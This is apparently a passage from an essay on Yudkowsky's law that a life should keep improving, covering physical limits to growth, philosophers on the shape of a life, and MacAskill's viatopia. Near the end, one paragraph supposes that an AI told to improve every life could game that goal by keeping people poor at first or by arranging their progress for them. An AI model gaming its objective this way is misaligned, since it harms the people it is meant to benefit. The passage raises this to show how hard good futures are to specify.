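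Hanson replied by asking whether this person would give up half his income for an *arbitrarily* small chance of playing god. If he wouldn't, the experience is worth only a finite amount to him. One of Caplan's readers made the same point by arguing that even if the god satisfies infinitely many desires, each may matter less than the one before. Their total value can then be finite, just as 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2.

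Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, calculated that 2% growth for another 8,200 years would require several economies the size of today's world economy per atom. Some readers saw no reason why that couldn't happen. In 2021 he asked them to imagine that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world produces in a year, and then to imagine a year made entirely of such seconds. If every atom in the galaxy were a person having that year, 2% growth would bring the economy to their combined value in about 9,150 years. (He counts ten times too many seconds in a year, but correcting this makes the date only 116 years earlier.) After another 1,200 years of growth, each of those people's years would have to be 20 billion times better.

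He concedes that this doesn't prove that anything is impossible. But he thinks a civilisation able to create so much value would probably first work out what people value and how to arrange matter to provide it, then quickly get close to the limit. This is also a problem for Yudkowsky's picture, because someone who could have nearly the best possible life immediately would have to hold back to improve by 2% a year.

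Sandberg and Manheim try to show that there must be a limit. On economic grounds, they argue that a civilisation can't expand faster than light, so its supply of matter grows at most as the cube of time, and any exponential growth eventually overtakes it. Even if people converted the entire galaxy into humans who each produced a googol dollars a year, growth over the next 100,000 years would average only about 0.3% a year.

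Sandberg and Manheim also have a more general argument, which doesn't tie value to matter in this way. To value an outcome at N dollars is, roughly, to prefer a 1 in N chance of it to a sure dollar. But if N is large enough, no possible evidence in the universe could convince someone who took that gamble and won that he had won, and they think it makes no sense to base a decision on a chance that small. They set the limit on N generously, at the number of possible quantum states of the visible universe.

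That number has more than 10¹²² digits. A quantity growing by 2% a year would take over 10¹²⁴ years to reach it, by which time, on current theories, all ordinary matter would have decayed. The general argument is therefore a good reason to think value is finite, but it does not limit anyone's lifespan to 19,000 years. That limit depends on a further assumption, that a given amount of matter can hold only so much value *for beings like us*. Hanson and Karnofsky make this seem likely for humans as they are now. They say less about redesigned minds, and both allow that such minds might be capable of much more.

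### Living with a limit

Yudkowsky's preferred answer to a finite limit is to hope for emortality, which means hoping for a gap in known physics. He points out that people often do things earlier generations called physically impossible, and he would bet that someone in the future will do at least one thing today's physicists rule out. But nobody can count on breaking a particular law. Engineers have found exceptions to Newton's theory of gravity, for example, but none to the conservation of energy.

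For improvement to last forever, several laws of physics as we now understand them would have to be wrong. Sandberg and Manheim explain that the universe's expansion is accelerating, so nothing from Earth can reach matter more than about 14.5 billion light years away. Current theories also predict that protons will decay and black holes will evaporate. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that a civilisation could think forever on a finite supply of energy by hibernating for longer and longer periods as the universe cooled. This fails in an accelerating universe, because the temperature never falls below a certain minimum. Sandberg and Manheim add that new physics has tightened the limits more often than it has loosened them, as when relativity ruled out kinds of motion that Newton's laws allowed.

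If there is no way out, Yudkowsky falls back on wanting one more day. He compares the wish to live forever to a proof by induction, which shows that something is true of the number 1, and that if it's true of any number, it's true of the next. If he wants one more day every day, his wish covers all the days there are, and he never has to picture eternity. Wanting more days doesn't provide the atoms he would need, though, and he says that if he can't have emortality, he would at least like to find out so he can get on with his life.

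## A rising path or a fixed best state: what the idea says about describing good futures

The eighth law in *31 Laws of Fun* reads, "Any particular individual's life should get better and better over time." It doesn't specify how fast or give a reason. An endless series of bigger and bigger prizes would satisfy it, but several of the other laws rule out that kind of life.

In the ninth law, Yudkowsky adds that people should not know exactly which improvements are coming, though they should look forward to finding out. This helps a little with the problem that people adapt to gains they can predict. In Rayo and Becker's model, though, happiness depends on how *good* someone expects the next year to be, and she can predict that correctly without knowing what the improvements will be. Similarly, a child whose birthday presents are always equally good soon learns how good the next ones will be,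 even if she can't guess what they are.

Yudkowsky also wants the inhabitants of Eutopia, his word for a future that would actually be good to live in, to grow stronger by using their own brains, their own bodies and tools they understand how to build. He complains that fictional utopias instead offer people more and more buttons that do less and less comprehensible things for them. *Free to Optimize* describes two ways a powerful helper can spoil this growth. The help can be so strong that the outcome no longer depends on people's choices, or they can rely on it so completely that they feel no pressure to use their own strength.

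Finally, people should get smarter fast enough to make sense of their old experiences, but not so fast that they can't absorb the new intelligence. This gives improvement a maximum speed as well as a minimum, and the calculations in "Continuous Improvement" use only the minimum. The minimum could be higher than the maximum. Yudkowsky admits that smarter people get bored faster, so a mind might need to grow by 2% a year to stay interested but be able to absorb only 1%.

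### Is improvement good in itself?

The eighth law could be true because people need improvement in order to get something else, or because a rising life is better in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) explains the difference by imagining someone who keeps asking what is good about a thing. Eventually the only answer left is "It just is", and the thing being asked about at that point is good in itself.

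Yudkowsky mostly treats improvement as a means. People need it because they adapt, get bored and have to make sense of ever more memories. If those are the only reasons, engineers might make improvement unnecessary, for instance by raising everyone's baseline happiness, as Pearce proposes. Yudkowsky (2006) had already asked whether someone designing a mind should create a child who wins the lottery and is no happier six months later than before she won. If the answer is no, a well-designed child would not need a second win to stay happy.

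To see whether anything else is at stake, imagine a woman who never adapts, never gets bored and has all the memory she needs. Would a given total of good things be worth more to her if they came in rising order?

Velleman (1991) argues in *Well-Being and Time* that the order of good and bad periods can affect how good a life is. He compares two lives. One starts with a deprived childhood and moves through years of struggle to success and a peaceful retirement. The other starts with a blissful childhood and early triumphs and ends in a miserable old age. He expects most people to think the first life better, even if every moment in one matches an equally good moment in the other. He also borrows an argument from the philosopher Connie Rosati. If a life's value were simply the sum of the value of its moments, someone reading the opening chapters of a biography should conclude that the subject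 is already fifteen good years ahead, but nobody reads them that way.

The philosopher Franz Brentano had stated the principle more directly. He held that a process that goes from worse to better is preferable to one that goes from better to worse, even if both contain the same amount of good. This view comes from his lectures on practical philosophy, which Olson, in *Brentano's Metaethics*, dates to between 1876 and 1894. Dorsey (2015) gives a looser version, in which the order of good and bad times *can* be a valuable feature of a life. His example compares O. J. Simpson's fall with the equally dramatic rise of an invented man called Nospmis.

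*It's Not the Slope that Matters* denies that the slope of well-being over a life has any value of its own. Its example is Benjamin Button, the F. Scott Fitzgerald character who is born old and grows younger. A Button who ages normally gets 2 units of well-being in infancy, 5 in childhood, 10 in young adulthood, 15 in middle age and 20 in old age. One who ages backwards gets the same amounts in reverse order. Both lives total 52, and the paper defends the view that they could be equally good.

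The ordinary life looks better because, at any moment, people want the best future open to them and would rather have bad things behind them than ahead. Both preferences favour the ordinary Button, but neither is a preference for a life that keeps improving. If the backwards Button's luck turned halfway through and he improved from then on, his life would be shaped like a V, and he would have exactly what he wanted. If he could only stay level or decline, he would choose to stay level, but that would hardly show that he values improvement.

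This explains well what people want while they are living their lives, but it works less well for someone who compares two finished lives and has no future in either. Velleman doesn't think the slope itself is what counts, though. He suspects that a politician offered ten years of success would not much care whether they came in his thirties or his fifties. The politician would care whether he was "at the top of a chute or the top of a ladder", because that changes what the success means. Winning an election after years of effort shows that the effort was worthwhile, while winning the lottery and retiring young might improve his life as much but would make the effort pointless.

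Velleman's example of two marriages compares lives in which well-being rises equally. In one, ten unhappy years end in divorce and a happy second marriage. In the other, the same ten unhappy years lead to happiness with the same partner. He thinks the second life may be better because the bad years contributed to the good ones. His argument therefore supports Yudkowsky's laws about personal effort, and another law against lives made of disconnected episodes, much more than it supports the eighth. Of the arguments here, only Brentano's principle makes improvement valuable in itself, and it rests on an intuition that the Button paper can largely explain away.

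It can also be hard to say what the slope of a life is. Bradley (2016), in *Well-Being at a Time*, notes that anyone who prefers improving lives must be able to say how well a person is doing at a given time. That is easy if well-being is pleasure, but harder if it is getting what one wants. For example, a girl wants to be an astronaut and becomes one as an adult. Some philosophers assign the benefit to the time when she had the desire, which would make her childhood better, so her life would improve less as she grew up. Bradley finds this unintuitive because nothing good had happened to her yet, and prefers to count the benefit only at times when she has the desire and it is fulfilled.

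### The case for staying level

Velleman and Brentano compare rising lives with falling ones. Yudkowsky's law also requires that a rising life be better than a level one, and the intuition for that is much weaker. A level life with the Buttons' total of 52 would have 10.4 units in each of the five stages. It is not obvious that anyone should give up that life for one with a miserable infancy and a splendid old age.

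However, the economist Amartya Sen has favoured equality between the moments of a life, as Velleman notes, and Bradley mentions the view that it can be unjust for a person to be much better off at one time than at another. On that view, a life that improves for thousands of years could be unjust to the person when they were young.

Even if rising is worth something, it can't be worth very much. Suppose a life's value is its total well-being plus a bonus of *k* units for every unit by which the last stage exceeds the first. If *k* is more than 1, parents could improve their child's life by making her infancy worse, since each unit she lost would add more than one unit to the bonus. That seems absurd, so *k* should be at most 1. The table shows the case where *k* is 1, the largest bonus this limit allows.

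| Life | Well-being in each stage | Total | Total with bonus (*k* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 2, 5, 10, 15, 20 | 52 | 70 |
| Falling | 20, 15, 10, 5, 2 | 52 | 34 |
| Level | 10.4 throughout | 52 | 52 |
| High plateau | 15 throughout | 75 | 75 |

The high plateau scores higher than the rising life, although it never reaches the rising life's best stage. A more complicated formula would change the numbers, but any large reward for rising gives people a reason to start low.

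Cahn and Vitrano, in *The Trajectory of a Life*, make a similar point with real careers. Professional athletes nearly always become famous early and never match that fame afterwards, and most actors' fame fades too. Cahn and Vitrano ask whether students would therefore turn down a career as a sports or film star. Probably few would, but a star's life may contain more good in total, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of the order in which good things come.

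A plateau is also more attractive if good things keep their value. A chapter that shares Velleman's title, *Well-Being and Time*, defends this view and agrees with Plato that people should want to possess the good eternally. In its account, a life's story matters only where it affects experience. The thousandth year of a friendship could then be worth as much as the first, provided the friends still enjoyed it.

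Several readers of *Continuous Improvement* preferred something like a fixed state of contentment. One recommended meditation, which teaches people to detach from their expectations. Another observed that the young tend to enjoy exploring and expanding while older people care more about keeping what they have built, and suspected that the whole reward system was a somewhat arbitrary product of past needs. If so, contentment might be a mature ideal rather than a failure of ambition. But an old person's contentment may also come from having less energy and time, and a transhuman might have plenty of both.

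The commenter with the bad memory would accept variation without growth. In the discussion of *[SEQ RERUN] Continuous Improvement*, another commenter thought that cycling through different pleasures was the natural thing to try where steady improvement was impossible. This is the most practical alternative. It keeps contrast and anticipation without needing growth in resources, but it requires people to forget or to enjoy repetition. Yudkowsky would object that a person who repeats the same pleasures learns nothing new.

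The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses whether interest runs out in *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book about what people would live for once technology had solved their practical problems. He distinguishes the feeling of boredom, which engineers could remove, from the question of whether a life is interesting. Egan's carver of table legs is never bored, but an outsider may still find his life dull. Bostrom also observes that people make their most profound discoveries as small children, when they learn that there is a world with lasting objects in it. By that standard, life gets less interesting after early childhood, and most adults cope with the decline. Other parts of life, such as love or skill, can improve in the meantime.

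A rising path and a plateau can also be almost identical. If someone covers half the remaining distance to the best possible life every century, her life gets better forever without reaching that limit. After ten centuries, less than 0.1% of the original distance remains. She satisfies the eighth law exactly, but her later gains are far too small to notice. So the disagreement is about how fast a life should improve, which depends on how much people adapt and how quickly they get bored.

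### Describing a path

H. G. Wells rejected the fixed ideal for whole societies in *A Modern Utopia* (1905). Earlier writers had imagined perfect states that had no need to change, and Wells thought Darwin had made such pictures obsolete. He wrote that a modern utopia had to be "not static but kinetic", one hopeful stage in a long ascent.

Wells was writing about societies, while Yudkowsky's law is about individuals. A school can stay the same every year while every pupil in it advances, and a society could likewise stay the same for a million years while every life in it improved, as long as new people kept arriving at the bottom and the oldest eventually left. A society could also grow richer with each generation while every person in it peaked at 25.

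The main consequence is that anyone describing a good future has to cover a stretch of time, because two worlds could look identical on a given day even if life was improving in one and getting much worse in the other. They also have to say how quickly people's lives may change and, if Velleman is right, how people came by what they have. They need to set a minimum standard too, because a life that improves for centuries can still start out wretched.

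Yudkowsky thinks that because value is complex, a galaxy shaped by a machine with randomly chosen goals would almost certainly be worthless. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) similarly argue that a great future is a narrow target, and that even a future of abundance could be a moral catastrophe. If the order and speed of events matter too, the target is harder to specify. An AI that judged the world only by its condition at one moment could not distinguish an improving world from a collapsing one if the two were alike at that moment.

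Telling an AI to make every life improve would not be safe either. It could raise its score by keeping people poor at first, or by arranging each person's progress so thoroughly that they had nothing left to plan. Yudkowsky's thirteenth law forbids the second, since people should make their own destinies. He suggests a world with stable rules that are the same for everyone, where the designer's effort goes into choosing good rules at the start. Some people would still have bad decades under such rules, so the eighth law makes more sense as a description of what usually happens in a well-designed world than as a guarantee to each person.

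### Whether preferences run out

All this assumes that "better" keeps its meaning as people change. Roko, a commenter on the sequence in 2009, doubted that it would. He argued that a human brain holds a finite amount of information about what its owner wants, and that the preferences people share contain even less. Satisfying those shared preferences might produce something like the Culture, the comfortable spacefaring society in Iain Banks's novels. After that, people would pick up new preferences more or less at random. For example, someone might see a flock of birds, wonder what it would be like to exist as a swarm, and try it.

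Vladimir Nesov replied that a short description can determine a lot of detail. A formula for pi fits on a note and determines the ten-thousandth digit, even though the note can't calculate anything. Human values might likewise determine the answers to questions that no human can yet imagine.

Roko answered that the later digits hardly affect the size of the number. Ten decimal places are enough to calculate the Earth's circumference from its diameter to within about a millimetre. Perhaps the hundredth day after a technological transformation would matter as little as the hundredth digit. Nesov suggested thinking of the digits as arriving one after another in time, with each needing to be right when it arrives. A later digit could then matter as much to the people alive at that point as the early digits do to people now.

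Nesov's reply shows that finite preferences need not run out. It doesn't show that human preferences behave like a formula, which Roko called an open question. Roko thought scientists had the best chance, because they want to understand the world and the truth doesn't depend on the route they take to it. He expected most other people to either settle into a utopia that suited their existing opinions or drift unpredictably.

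Yudkowsky's advice makes the problem worse. He thinks Benjamin Franklin would find parts of the modern world horrifying because it has improved, and he tells writers that they are doing well if their ideals change as they imagine a better world. Such a change could come from discovery or just drift, and the person who has changed will tend to approve of it either way.

### Postponing the good part

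Another commenter raised a puzzle about growth. Suppose that people who put off being happy for a year can be ten times as happy the next year, and that they can make this choice every year. Waiting one more year always looks better than stopping, but people who always wait are never happy. Someone suggested dividing resources between growth and enjoyment.

The division ensures that people enjoy something, but it doesn't determine which plan is best. If invested resources grow tenfold in a year, people who invest half of what they have each year and use up the rest will see their resources grow fivefold annually. If they invest 60% instead, their resources will grow sixfold, and they will enjoy less in the first two years but more in every year after that. For any share short of everything, investing slightly more gives people more to enjoy in the long run, but if they invest everything,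 they enjoy nothing.

Physical limits remove the paradox, since waiting brings no further benefit once growth stops. But a planner who only added up happiness might still be tempted to sacrifice thousands of years of people's lives for a magnificent ending. Yudkowsky's law gives a reason to start enjoying things early only if it comes with a minimum standard for life in the present.

### Viatopia

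In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill recommends aiming for a good intermediate position, which he calls a viatopia. This is a state of society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He intends the proposal as a guide for the transition to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every field. He compares aiming for a viatopia to the approach of a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do with her life but knows that a good education will keep her options open.

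MacAskill rejects utopianism, the attempt to work out an ideal end state and aim for it, because every generation has been confident about its perfect society and later generations have found the results appalling. He also rejects protopianism, the futurist Kevin Kelly's term for solving the most urgent problems one by one. During a rapid transition many huge problems will arrive together, and people who only look for the next improvement may take short-term gains that make the long-term future worse.

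His provisional list for a viatopia includes material abundance, very low catastrophic risk and the ability to avoid war. It also includes keeping many futures possible and helping people reflect on their values, with enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

Neither viatopia nor Yudkowsky's rising path requires anyone to describe the best possible world in advance. But MacAskill judges a society by which futures it can still reach, while Yudkowsky judges a life partly by whether it keeps improving. People in a viatopia might live at a steady level for centuries while they debated what to do, and the best future they eventually chose might be a plateau. Everyone's life might also improve every year in a society that was closing off its best options.

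MacAskill's objection to protopianism applies to the eighth law if a whole society follows it strictly. A society that insisted on improving every life every year could never accept a temporary decline to reach a better state later, just as a hiker who only walks uphill will stop at the first summit even if there is a higher one across the valley.
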